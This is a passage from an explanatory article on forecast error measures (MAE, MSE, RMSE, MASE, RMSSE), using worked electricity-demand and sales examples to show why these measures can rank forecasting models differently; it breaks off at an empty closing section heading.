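# MAE, MSE and RMSE in time-series forecasting: what each measures and why they can rank models differently

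## What MAE, MSE and RMSE measure

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as a town's daily electricity use. The mean absolute error (MAE), mean squared error (MSE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) are common ways to summarise, in one number, how far forecasts of a series fell from the actual values. A lower number means better forecasts. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, note that machine-learning studies which predict a continuous quantity have no agreed standard measure, and that many use MSE and RMSE, or MAE.

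The choice of measure matters because MAE can rank the same models differently from MSE and RMSE.

### Seven days of history, four days to forecast

Suppose a utility knows a small town's daily electricity demand for one week, Monday to Sunday, in megawatt-hours (MWh): 500, 514, 512, 498, 500, 486 and 488. On Sunday night it wants a figure for each of the next four days. Each figure is a point forecast, a single number with no range or probability attached. Sunday night is the forecast origin, the last moment whose data the forecasts may use, and the four days ahead are the forecast horizon. (A week of history is far too little for a serious model of electricity demand, but it keeps the arithmetic short.)

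To test a model, forecasters simulate this situation with data they already have. They use a train-test split, fitting the model to the earlier part of the series and scoring it on the later part. A good score on the training data would be weak evidence that the model forecasts well, because a model with enough parameters can fit any training data perfectly, as the teaching slides *Forecast Quality* (2026) point out. The test data must also stay out of every step of the training. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, warn against smoothing or normalising a whole series before splitting it. For instance, subtracting the average of all eleven days from the example series would leak information about the last four days into the first seven.

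The M5 competition of 2020, a contest to forecast Walmart's daily unit sales, used the same kind of split on a much larger scale. The organisers gave entrants 1,913 days of sales for training and held back the next 28 days for validation, with a live leaderboard showing teams their scores (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). The organisers then released those 28 days and scored the final forecasts, which had their origin at day 1,941 and a horizon of 28 days.

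Back in the small town, two models have made their forecasts and the four days have passed. All figures are in MWh.

| Day | Demand | Model A forecast | Model A error | Model B forecast | Model B error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 505 | 502 | +3 | 499 | +6 |
| Tuesday | 511 | 512 | −1 | 513 | −2 |
| Wednesday | 520 | 511 | +9 | 510 | +10 |
| Thursday | 503 | 506 | −3 | 501 | +2 |

*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) defines the forecast error as the observed value minus the forecast. This report does the same, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. Some forecasters subtract the observed value from the forecast instead. *Error measures*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, does so because many people find it more natural for a forecast that is too high to have a positive error. MAE, MSE and RMSE are the same either way, because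 absolute values and squares both discard the sign.

### Three summaries of the same errors

Write $e_t$ for the error on day $t$ and $n$ for the number of forecasts. Then

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t|, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}.$$

For Model A, this gives

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{3+1+9+3}{4} = 4, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{9+1+81+9}{4} = 25, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{25} = 5.$$

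The same steps for Model B give an MAE of 5, an MSE of 36 and an RMSE of 6, all higher than Model A's.

MAE is the average size of the misses, in the same units as the data. Model A's is 4 MWh. Its MSE is 25 *squared* megawatt-hours, which is hard to picture. Taking the square root restores the original units and gives an RMSE of 5 MWh. This is higher than the average miss of 4 MWh because squaring gives more weight to large misses, here Wednesday's.

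RMSE does have a familiar interpretation when the errors average out to zero: it then equals their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. When the errors don't average out to zero, MSE splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{MSE} = (\text{mean error})^2 + \text{variance of the errors}.$$

Model A's errors have a mean of +2 and a variance of 21, so its MSE is 2² + 21 = 25. Model B's have a mean of +4 and a variance of 20, so its MSE is 4² + 20 = 36. Model B's errors are slightly less scattered, but its MSE is higher because its forecasts are 4 MWh too low on average. Forecasters use the term "bias" for such a persistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. MAE, MSE and RMSE don't show bias separately, but the mean error does because it keeps the signs of the errors.

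A low MAE or MSE doesn't rule out bias. In an example from *Error measures*, demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. A flat forecast of 11 is unbiased, and its MAE and MSE are both 1. Another forecast follows the alternation but is half a unit too low every month, which gives an MAE of 0.5 and an MSE of 0.25. The biased forecast therefore scores better on both measures. According to the chapter, whether it is also the better one to use depends on the plans based on it, such as how much stock to hold.

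### Why MSE and RMSE always agree on one test set

Taking the square root preserves order, so MSE and RMSE always rank models the same way on the same test set. Reporting both in a results table therefore adds no information about which model is best. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) sensibly lists "MSE/RMSE" as one of the two widely reported measures of this kind, alongside MAE.

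The percentage gap between models does differ between MSE and RMSE. On the same eight forecasts, Model A's MSE is 31% lower than Model B's, but its RMSE is only 17% lower. A reader who compares improvements across papers needs to know which metric each paper used. MSE and RMSE are also guaranteed to rank models in the same order only on a single test set, and the orders can differ once researchers average RMSE over several.

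MAE cannot be calculated from MSE, so it provides additional information. A model that missed by exactly 5 MWh every day would have the same MSE as Model A, 25, but an MAE of 5, compared with Model A's 4. In *QuitoBench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, the model with the lowest MAE also had the lowest MSE in only 54.4% of individual forecasting instances.

Researchers often compare rankings of many models with the Spearman correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. On one test set, the Spearman correlation between the MSE and RMSE rankings is always 1, unless all the models tie.

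### What happens when the units change

MAE, MSE and RMSE are all scale-dependent measures, so their values change with the units or the size of the series. Recording the town's demand in kilowatt-hours (kWh) instead of megawatt-hours multiplies every error by 1,000, although the forecasts are no worse. Model A's MAE rises from 4 to 4,000 and its RMSE from 5 to 5,000. Its MSE rises from 25 to 25 million because the factor of 1,000 is squared.

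This doesn't affect a comparison of models on a single series. Model B's figures grow by the same factors, to 5,000, 6,000 and 36 million, and Model A still has the lower error on every measure. But a reader can't judge a single figure without knowing the series. *Error measures* gives the example of an MAE of 15, which is excellent if average demand is about 2,000 and poor if it is 30.

Averaging MAE over unlike series can cause problems. Suppose the utility also forecasts demand for one school, which uses a few MWh a day. For the school, Model A's MAE is 0.6 MWh and Model B's is 0.2 MWh. The utility averages each model's town and school MAEs twice, first with both in MWh, then with the town in MWh and the school in kWh.

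| Units for the school | Model | MAE, town | MAE, school | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MWh | A | 4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| MWh | B | 5 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| kWh | A | 4 | 600 | 302 |
| kWh | B | 5 | 200 | 102.5 |

Model A ranks first in the upper half of the table and Model B in the lower half, although each model's forecasts are the same in both. Mixing MWh and kWh would be an accident, and converting to one unit would fix it. Averaging errors across electricity demand, temperatures and share prices has the same flaw, but those series have no common unit to convert to.

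Common units don't fully solve the problem either. With everything in MWh, the town largely determines the result, and Model B's threefold advantage on the school barely affects it. Similarly, if a retailer sells tens of one product each month and thousands of another, the average MAE depends almost entirely on the fast seller, although the slow seller may matter as much or more. Squaring the errors makes the imbalance worse. Large series sometimes ought to dominate (for example, a utility that buys power for the town and the school together may care only about total MWh), but the forecaster should choose that weighting deliberately.

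### MASE and RMSSE

Hyndman and Koehler proposed dividing each model's error by a yardstick from the series itself: the average error that a very simple forecast would have made on the training data. That simple forecast is usually the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. For seasonal data it is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. The result is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). Write $y_t$ for the observed value at time $t$, $m$ for the number of steps in a season and $d_t = y_t - y_{t-m}$ for the simple forecast's error at time $t$. In a training set of $T$ observations, the first $m$ have no earlier season to copy, which leaves $K = T - m$ such errors. Then

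$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE on the test data}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} |d_t|}.$$

Setting $m = 1$ gives the plain naive version. Daily data with a weekly pattern would call for $m = 7$, and monthly data with a yearly pattern for $m = 12$. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), which the M5 competition used with $m = 1$, has squares in place of absolute values and a root over the whole fraction:

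$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{MSE on the test data}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} d_t^2}}.$$

In the town's training week, demand changed from one day to the next by 14, 2, 14, 2, 14 and 2 MWh. These changes average 8 MWh, and their squares average 100. Model A therefore has a MASE of 4/8 = 0.5 and an RMSSE of √(25/100) = 0.5, while Model B has 0.625 and 0.6. The megawatt-hours cancel, so a change of units has no effect. On a given series the denominator is the same for every model, so MASE ranks models exactly as MAE does, and RMSSE as RMSE does.

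Scaling helps when averaging errors over several series. If the school's demand typically changed by 0.4 MWh from day to day during training, Model A's MASE for the school is 1.5 and Model B's is 0.5. Averaging these with the town's scores gives 1.0 for Model A and about 0.56 for Model B, regardless of the units. An unweighted average treats the school and the town as equally important. The M5 organisers didn't want that for Walmart's products, so they weighted each series' RMSSE by its dollar sales over the last 28 days of the training data.

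A model can beat the naive forecast over the test period and still have a MASE above 1. MASE divides the model's error by the naive forecast's one-step-ahead error in training, while the model may have to forecast many steps ahead. In the example, a naive forecast made on Sunday would predict 488 MWh for all four days and miss by 17, 23, 32 and 15 MWh, for a MASE of about 2.7. *Error measures* cites values of 1.38 for monthly data, 1.43 for quarterly and 2.28 for yearly as evidence that good methods often score above 1. For the same reason, Hewamalage and colleagues caution against comparing MASE values from datasets with different horizons.

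If the training series never changes, the MASE denominator is zero and the measure is undefined. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid this. A short history also makes the denominator noisy, because 24 monthly observations contain only 12 year-on-year differences. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares Google's TimesFM-3 with classical models on simulated data. Across repeated runs of one simulated process, the standard deviation of the MASE denominator was 33% of its mean with 24 observations and 9% with 200. MASE values for such short series are therefore imprecise, but ratios between two models on the same series are much less affected.

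## Why squaring gives large misses more weight, and how rankings reverse

Absolute and squared measures can rank models differently on a single series because squaring gives large misses more weight. Doubling a miss from 3 to 6 doubles its absolute error but quadruples its squared error, from 9 to 36.

The difference also shows in the cost of one further unit of error. Under absolute error that cost is always 1. Under squared error, a miss that grows from $x$ to $x+1$ adds

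$$(x+1)^2 - x^2 = 2x + 1,$$

so growing from 1 to 2 adds 3, and growing from 9 to 10 adds 19. A forecaster who can take one unit off a single day's miss lowers MAE by the same amount whichever day it is, but lowers MSE most by fixing the worst day. In MAE a miss of 9 weighs as much as nine misses of 1. In MSE it weighs as much as 81 of them.

Whether the extra weight is useful depends on what causes the large misses and how much harm they do. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend squared errors when outliers are of interest and the forecasts need to capture them. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) similarly recommends RMSE if large errors are operationally dangerous, and MAE if extreme deviations are rare anomalies that shouldn't dominate the result. A faulty measurement can also produce a large miss, and squaring gives that miss just as much extra weight. For this reason,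 Brassington (2017), in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, favours MAE for real-time ocean forecasting, where bad observations are likely, but says RMSE might be preferable for large samples that have passed quality control.

### Ten errors and two winners

Two new models, A and B, forecast the same ten days. Model A misses by 2 every day. Model B misses by 1 on nine days and by 9 on the other.

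| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute errors | 10 × 2 = 20 | 9 × 1 + 9 = 18 |
| MAE | 2 | 1.8 |
| Sum of squared errors | 10 × 4 = 40 | 9 × 1 + 81 = 90 |
| MSE | 4 | 9 |
| RMSE | 2 | 3 |

Model B has the lower MAE but Model A has the lower RMSE, so the ranking reverses. Model B's one bad day accounts for half of its total absolute error but 90% of its total squared error.

The rankings reverse only when Model B's large miss is between about 5.6 and 11. If that miss is $x$ and the other nine stay at 1, the two models tie on MAE when $9 + x = 20$, so at $x = 11$. They tie on RMSE when $9 + x^2 = 40$, so at about $x = 5.6$. Below this range Model B scores better on both measures, and above it Model A does.

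Raising each miss to a power $p$ and averaging the results gives MAE when $p = 1$ and MSE when $p = 2$. With the original miss of 9, Model A has the lower average once $p$ exceeds about 1.2, so squaring is more than enough to reverse the ranking.

This example holds regardless of how the models produced their forecasts. Rankings can also reverse because one model estimates the median of the possible outcomes and another estimates the mean.

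### How far apart MAE and RMSE can be

The variance of any set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. For the sizes of the misses, $|e_t|$, the average of the squares is MSE and the average is MAE. Therefore

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{variance of } |e_t|.$$

Model B's misses are 0.8 below their average of 1.8 on nine days and 7.2 above it on one. Their variance is (9 × 0.64 + 51.84)/10 = 5.76, and adding the square of their average, 3.24, gives the model's MSE of 9. Model A's misses don't vary, so its RMSE equals its MAE.

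Brassington attributes RMSE's greater sensitivity to a few outliers to this variance term, and suggests a graph that shows both parts. Each model is a point, with its MAE on one axis and the standard deviation of its misses on the other. The point's distance from the origin is the model's RMSE, by Pythagoras's theorem. Model A, at (2, 0), has an RMSE of 2, and Model B, at (1.8, 2.4), has an RMSE of 3.

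The identity gives a lower bound at once. A variance can't be negative, so RMSE can't be less than MAE. For an upper bound, square the sum of the misses. The result contains every squared miss plus some cross-products, none of them negative, so

$$\sum e_t^2 \le \Big(\sum |e_t|\Big)^2, \quad\text{which means}\quad n \cdot \text{MSE} \le n^2 \cdot \text{MAE}^2.$$

Dividing by $n$ and taking the root gives the full range:

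$$\text{MAE} \le \text{RMSE} \le \sqrt{n} \times \text{MAE}.$$

For a given MAE, RMSE is lowest when all the misses are the same size and highest when a single forecast contains all the error, as Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura (2017) note in *Climate and other models may be more accurate than reported*. With ten forecasts and an MAE of 1.8, RMSE can lie anywhere from 1.8 to 5.69.

Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura compared RMSE and MAE on real data by estimating monthly rainfall at South American weather stations from the readings of surrounding stations. RMSE exceeded MAE by more at some stations nearer the equator, where rainfall tends to be heavier and more variable. In *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)* (2005), Willmott and Matsuura reject RMSE as a measure of average error, partly because of this dependence on variability.

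A longer test period leaves more room for a rare, very large miss, so the upper bound grows with $\sqrt{n}$, but RMSE itself doesn't automatically grow. Repeating Model B's ten errors ten times gives 100 errors with the same MAE of 1.8 and the same RMSE of 3.

### What the ratio of RMSE to MAE reveals

Dividing the identity by MAE² and taking the root gives

$$\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\text{MAE}} = \sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } |e_t|}{\text{MAE}}\right)^2}.$$

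The ratio therefore measures how uneven the misses are relative to their average size. It has no units, and it is 1 for Model A and 1.67 for Model B. For some standard error distributions centred on zero, it has a fixed value:

| Distribution of errors | MAE | RMSE | RMSE/MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every value from −*a* to *a* equally likely | *a*/2 | *a*/√3 | 1.155 |
| Normal: the bell curve, with standard deviation σ | σ√(2/π) | σ | 1.253 |
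| Laplace: more very small and very large errors, with scale *b* | *b* | *b*√2 | 1.414 |

Real errors can be more uneven than any of these. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, a random forest (a common machine-learning method) predicted California house prices with an average MAE of 0.3308 and RMSE of 0.5085, a ratio of 1.54. For household power consumption, the figures were 0.0216 and 0.0401. The ratio was higher, at 1.86, because spikes in power use produced a few very large errors.

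The ratio also gives an exact condition for a reversal. If Model B has the lower MAE, Model A has the lower RMSE only if

$$\frac{\text{B's ratio}}{\text{A's ratio}} > \frac{\text{A's MAE}}{\text{B's MAE}}.$$

In the ten-day example, the left side is 1.67 and the right side is 1.11. Two models with the same ratio of RMSE to MAE rank in the same order on both metrics, however much their accuracy differs. But when two models are close in accuracy, a modest difference in the shape of their error distributions is enough to reverse the ranking. A model with Laplace errors needs an MAE about 11% lower than that of a model with normal errors to match its RMSE. If its MAE is lower by less than that, its RMSE is higher.

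Karunasingha (2022), in *Root mean square error or mean absolute error? Use their ratio as well*, argues for using the ratio alongside the two measures, based on derivations for symmetric errors with a mean of zero and on tests with common distributions, a benchmark time series and a real dataset. When two models' errors have the same type of distribution, Karunasingha recommends comparing them by MAE if the tails are heavier than the normal distribution's, by RMSE if they are lighter, and by either if they are close to normal. When the types differ, MAE and RMSE alone can lead to wrong conclusions, and the ratio helps show which type each model's errors have.

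Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, explains that the model that makes the observed data most probable is the one with the lowest MSE if errors are independent and normal, and the one with the lowest MAE if they are independent and Laplace. The measures differ because large errors are much less likely under a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 1, an error of 2 has 14% of the probability density of an error of 0, and an error of 4 has only 0.03%. Under a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, the figures are 14% and 1.8%. An error of 4 is therefore much stronger evidence against a model if its errors are assumed to be normal. Hodson adds that many real errors fit neither distribution.

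The ratio of RMSE to MAE is easy to calculate from the two measures, but it is also easy to over-interpret. Karunasingha's derivations assume a mean error of zero, and bias can hide heavy tails. Suppose Model B's forecasts were all too low, and a fault then lowered each by a further 10. The misses would be 11 nine times and 19 once, for an MAE of 11.8 and an RMSE of 12.04. The ratio would fall from 1.67 to 1.02, although the errors would be just as scattered as before.

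Different distributions can also have the same ratio of RMSE to MAE. A model whose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 on half the days and 3 on the other half has a ratio of 1.40, almost the Laplace value. A high ratio shows that the misses are uneven, but not why. With only ten forecasts, a single bad day can determine the ratio.

### When a reversal is impossible

A stronger test uses all the errors instead of two averages. It sorts each model's absolute errors from largest to smallest and keeps a running total. If Model A's running total never exceeds Model B's, Model A does at least as well on MAE, RMSE and every other increasing convex loss.

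A loss assigns a penalty to each miss. It is increasing if a larger miss never gets a smaller penalty, and convex if each further unit of error adds at least as much penalty as the one before. Absolute error and squared error meet both conditions. A loss that stops rising beyond some size of miss isn't convex, because further error then adds no penalty.

The proof is short. Write the sorted misses as $a_1 \ge a_2 \ge \dots \ge a_n$ for Model A and $b_1 \ge b_2 \ge \dots \ge b_n$ for Model B. Let $D_k$ be B's running total minus A's after $k$ misses, so the condition is that no $D_k$ is negative. A convex loss $L$ never lies below its tangent lines, so

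$$L(b_i) - L(a_i) \ge s_i\,(b_i - a_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the slope of $L$ at $a_i$. These slopes are never negative, because $L$ is increasing, and they never rise from one $i$ to the next, because $L$ is convex and the misses run from largest to smallest. Adding up over all $n$ misses and regrouping the terms gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(b_i - a_i) = s_n D_n + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} (s_k - s_{k+1})\,D_k \ge 0.$$

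Model B's total loss is therefore at least as high as Model A's.

For the ten-day example, the running totals are:

| Largest misses included | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Model B | 9 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 17 | 18 |

Model A's running total is lower at first, equal after eight misses and higher after nine, so neither model passes the test against the other and a reversal is possible. For the town electricity forecasts with MAEs of 4 and 5 MWh, the better model's running total is lower at every step (9, 12, 15 and 16, against 10, 16, 18 and 20), so no increasing convex loss could reverse that ranking.

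The first and last columns allow a quick check for ranking reversals. The first shows each model's worst miss, and the last shows its MAE before division by $n$. If the model with the lower MAE has the larger worst miss, some increasing convex loss will reverse the MAE ranking.

That loss needn't be squared error, however. If Model B's bad day were a miss of only 4, Model B would win on both MAE (1.3 against 2) and RMSE (1.58 against 2). The running totals would still cross, since Model B's largest miss (4) would still exceed Model A's (2). A utility with enough reserve to absorb any miss up to 3 units would pay nothing for Model A's errors but would pay for one of Model B's, so it would be right to choose Model A even though both measures favor Model B.

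*Robust Forecast Comparison* (Jin, Corradi and Swanson, 2016) develops a related test for economic forecasts. For each threshold, it compares the average amount by which the two models' errors exceed that threshold. It treats positive and negative errors separately, which makes it stricter than the running-total test. Suppose one model's forecasts are always 2 too low and another's are always 3 too high. The first model wins the running-total test because its errors are smaller. But if each unit of shortage costs ten times as much as a unit of surplus, the first model's errors cost 20 a day and the second's cost 3. To win the stricter test, a model must also do better under lopsided convex losses like this one.

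They also account for chance, because two running totals might cross in a small sample even if one model is truly better. In their simulations, one version of the test was unreliable at some settings with 100 forecasts but worked well with 1,000. In *Robust forecast superiority testing*, Corradi, Jin and Swanson (2023) later replaced these tests with versions valid under more general conditions.

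Jin and colleagues applied their tests to six currencies' exchange rates against the US dollar, using daily data from 1992 to 2002. One model used today's exchange rate as the forecast for three months ahead, and the other used the three-month forward rate, the price already agreed for a future exchange. Today's rate was better for five currencies on both MSE and MAE, and the convex-loss test gave the same result. For the British pound, the forward rate had a clearly lower MSE, but the difference in MAE wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.155), and the convex-loss test showed no overall winner. A researcher who reported only MSE would have had a much firmer conclusion about the pound than one who reported only MAE, although the ranking didn't fully reverse.

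### Direction, order and circumstances

MAE and RMSE don't depend on the order or the signs of the errors, so Model A's ten misses of 2 could come from very different forecasts. For example, if a shop orders exactly the amount its daily sales forecast predicts, a positive error means that it ordered too little.

| Model A's errors, in order | MAE | RMSE | Mean error | Largest accumulated shortfall |
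|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 every day | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| +2 for five days, then −2 for five days | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| +2 and −2 on alternate days | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

MSE equals the squared mean error plus the variance of the errors. The top row's MSE of 4 comes entirely from bias (2² + 0), while the other rows' MSE of 4 comes entirely from scatter (0² + 4). But this breakdown is the same for five days of shortage followed by five of surplus as for a daily alternation, although the shop would need five times as much spare stock to cover the five-day shortage. Telling these patterns apart requires a measure that depends on the order of the errors, such as the correlation between each error and the next, which is 0.7 for the two five-day runs and −0.9 for the alternating errors.

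In *Mean squared error, deconstructed*, Hodson, Over and Foks (2021) recommend splitting MSE into more parts than bias and scatter, each with its own meaning, such as season or variability. They demonstrate the method on three models' predictions of river flow at 1,021 US gauges. An advantage of squared error is that it splits exactly in this way, whereas MAE has no equally simple split into bias and scatter.

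An overall average also doesn't show the conditions in which a model fails. Although squaring gives large misses more weight, a low overall RMSE doesn't guarantee good forecasts of rare conditions. *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts* (2026) compares three forecasts of sea-surface temperature and sea level, and calculates RMSE separately for extreme values, using the 10th and 90th percentiles as thresholds. RMSE was generally higher for the extremes than for the full sample, in which ordinary conditions greatly outnumber them. The three forecasts also differed more on cold extremes than on warm ones.

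### A sharp peak, one hour late

Timing causes a further problem when a series has sharp peaks. Suppose a household uses 11 kWh of electricity in the fifth of ten hours and 1 kWh in each of the others. A forecast that puts a peak of the right height in the sixth hour is 10 kWh too low in the fifth hour and 10 kWh too high in the sixth. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because one mistake in timing produces two large errors. A forecast of 1 kWh for every hour misses the peak entirely but has only one large error, in the fifth hour.

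| Forecast | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct peak, one hour late | 2 | 4.47 |
| 1 kWh every hour | 1 | 3.16 |
| 2 kWh every hour | 1.8 | 3 |

The late peak has the worst score on both measures, although it is the only one of the three forecasts that would help someone decide when to charge a battery. The measures also disagree about the best flat forecast, with MAE lowest at the median, 1 kWh, and RMSE lowest at the mean, 2 kWh. (The 2 kWh forecast has exactly Model B's misses, nine of 1 and one of 9.)

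Haben, Ward and colleagues (2014), in *A new error measure for forecasts*, found the same problem in half-hourly smart-meter data from British homes. They compared a flat forecast, equal to the average of the previous seven days, with two forecasts designed to reproduce the household's daily pattern. One copied the same day of the previous week, and the other combined several past weeks. They used fourth powers of the errors instead of squares to penalise missed peaks heavily. The flat forecast beat both of the others in two of the three households they studied in detail.

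Haben and colleagues then let each forecast value move by up to an hour and a half in either direction, and scored the best rearrangement. They tested this adjusted error on 600 households:

| Result for the household | Copy of last week | Combination of past weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the flat forecast without adjustment | 105 | 360 |
| Beat it only after adjustment | 270 | 208 |
| Didn't beat it | 225 | 32 |

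With the adjustment, the copy of last week beat the flat forecast in 63% of households, up from 18%, so much of its apparent failure was due to timing. However, a wide enough window would give a good score to a peak forecast at the wrong time of day. Haben and colleagues say the right width depends on how the forecast will be used, and they also report how far the values had to move.

A simpler option is to score the timing separately. *SPLICE* (2026), which reconstructs missing stretches of data, does this for daily electricity peaks because grid operators schedule plants and reserves around the hour of highest demand. Its two types of model compared somewhat differently on timing than on reconstruction error.

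A smooth pattern can be mistimed by much more than a spike before a flat forecast has a lower MSE. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) models a weather feature as a wave of amplitude $A$ and gives the MSE of a displaced copy as $A^2(1 - \cos\varphi)$, where $\varphi$ is the displacement as an angle and 360° is one full wavelength. A flat forecast that omits the wave has an MSE of $A^2/2$, so the displaced wave has a higher MSE once $\varphi$ exceeds 60°, or one-sixth of a wavelength. For a smooth daily cycle, that is a delay of four hours, whereas the one-hour spike above had a higher MSE than a flat forecast when it was only one hour late.

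The same paper calculates that a displacement of 50 km adds 1,600 times as much MSE for a storm-scale wave about 200 km long as for a planetary wave about 8,000 km long. That figure uses an approximation for small displacements, and the full cosine formula gives about 1,300.

The double penalty affects how models learn as well as how they score. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, explain why AI weather models trained to minimise MSE produce forecasts that are too smooth. Suppose the outcome and the forecast both average zero, the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the forecast has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the correlation between them is $\rho$. The expected MSE is then

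$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho,$$

which is lowest at $\sigma = \rho$. If the correlation is 0.6, a forecast with realistic variability ($\sigma = 1$) has an MSE of 0.8, and one with its swings reduced to 60% of their natural size has an MSE of 0.64. A flat forecast has an MSE of 1, so a forecast with realistic variability beats it only if the correlation is above 0.5. This is the 60° limit again, since the cosine of 60° is 0.5.

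In GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, this smoothing made the 2022 winter storm Eunice too weak in a forecast three and a half days ahead. Subich and colleagues changed the training loss so that a model could no longer lower it by shrinking features whose position it couldn't predict. After further training with the new loss, the finest detail GraphCast could represent realistically improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, and its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength also improved. But by the formula above, if two forecasts have the same positive but imperfect correlation with the outcome, the one with realistic variability has the higher MSE, so a comparison based on MSE alone would favour the smoother one.

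## Why absolute error rewards the median and squared error the mean

Forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes minimizes expected squared error, while forecasting their median, the value with half the probability on either side, minimizes expected absolute error. When the mean and median differ, no single forecast can be best on both measures. Two forecasters who agree about what is likely to happen can therefore issue different numbers, one with the lower MAE and the other with the lower MSE.

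### A product that sells on four days in ten

Suppose a shop sells a product only in packs of ten. Each day it sells nothing with probability 0.6 and ten units with probability 0.4. The median is 0, because more than half of days have no sales, and the mean is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The expected error of a forecast is its average error over many such days.

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
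|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 |
| 4 (the mean) | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8 | 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 36 = 24 |
| 10 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60 |

A forecast of 0 has the lowest MAE in the table, and a forecast of 4 has the lowest MSE, even though both are based on the same information.

**Squared error.** Write $Y$ for the uncertain outcome, $\mu$ for its mean and $x$ for the forecast. The error $Y - x$ is the sum of $Y - \mu$, which is luck, and $\mu - x$, which is the forecaster's choice. Squaring and averaging gives

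$$\mathbb{E}(Y-x)^2 = \mathbb{E}(Y-\mu)^2 + 2(\mu-x)\,\mathbb{E}(Y-\mu) + (\mu-x)^2.$$

The middle term is zero because $Y$ is on average equal to $\mu$, so

$$\mathbb{E}(Y-x)^2 = \text{variance of } Y + (x-\mu)^2.$$

The forecaster can't change the variance, and the other term is zero only at $x = \mu$. For the shop's product the variance is 24, so the expected squared error is $24 + (x - 4)^2$, which is 24 at the mean and 40 at the median.

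**Absolute error.** Suppose the forecaster raises the forecast by a small amount $\delta$, without passing any possible outcome. If the outcome turns out to be above the forecast, the miss shrinks by $\delta$. Otherwise it grows by $\delta$. The expected absolute error therefore changes by

$$\delta\,\big[P(Y \le x) - P(Y > x)\big].$$

Raising the forecast reduces the expected absolute error as long as more than half of the probability lies above the forecast, and increases it once more than half lies at or below it. The median therefore minimizes the expected absolute error. For the shop's product, each unit added to a forecast between 0 and 10 raises the expected absolute error by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it grows from 4 at a forecast of 0 to 4.8 at a forecast of 4.

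Under absolute error, the best forecast depends only on the probability of outcomes on each side of it, not on how far away they are. If the packs held 1,000 units instead of ten, the median would still be 0 but the mean would be 400. Distant outcomes affect a squared-error forecast more because squaring gives large misses more weight.

A small change in probability can also make the median jump. If the chance of a sale rises from 49% to 51%, the mean moves from 4.9 to 5.1, but the median jumps from 0 to 10. At exactly 50%, every forecast from 0 to 10 has the same expected absolute error, 5. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) works through this case with outcomes of 0 and 1. Absolute loss doesn't favor any forecast between 0 and 1, yet in practice the trained model usually settles nearer the mean. One advantage of forecasting 0.5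 is that its expected absolute error is the same whatever the true probability is.

### When every model forecasts zero

MAE can fail to distinguish between models on series with many zeros, which are common. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) tested four sizes of Chronos, a family of pretrained forecasting models, on daily rainfall at US gauges. About 73% of days were dry, so the median of a model's sampled forecasts was zero on most days. The 46-million-parameter version had an average MASE of 0.6398, the same as a forecast of zero rain every day would have had.

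The smallest model, with 20 million parameters, had exactly the same MASE as each of the larger ones, which had up to 709 million, on at least 97% of the test windows. The models may not have been equally good at predicting rain, because MASE depended almost entirely on how much rain fell. Yang and colleagues therefore based their conclusions on the models' training loss. They recommend checking that a metric changes when the model does before reporting it.

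A zero forecast is sure to be among the most accurate by MAE only if at least half of the periods are empty. The R-bloggers post *Are you sure you’re precise?* (2019) overstates this by saying it always holds for intermittent demand, meaning demand with many empty periods. If the shop's product sold on six days in ten, the median would be 10. The post's more important point is that choosing the model with the lowest MAE favours forecasts near the median, however the models were fitted, although some people think the link between squared error and the mean matters only when fitting a model.

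### Medians don't add up to the total

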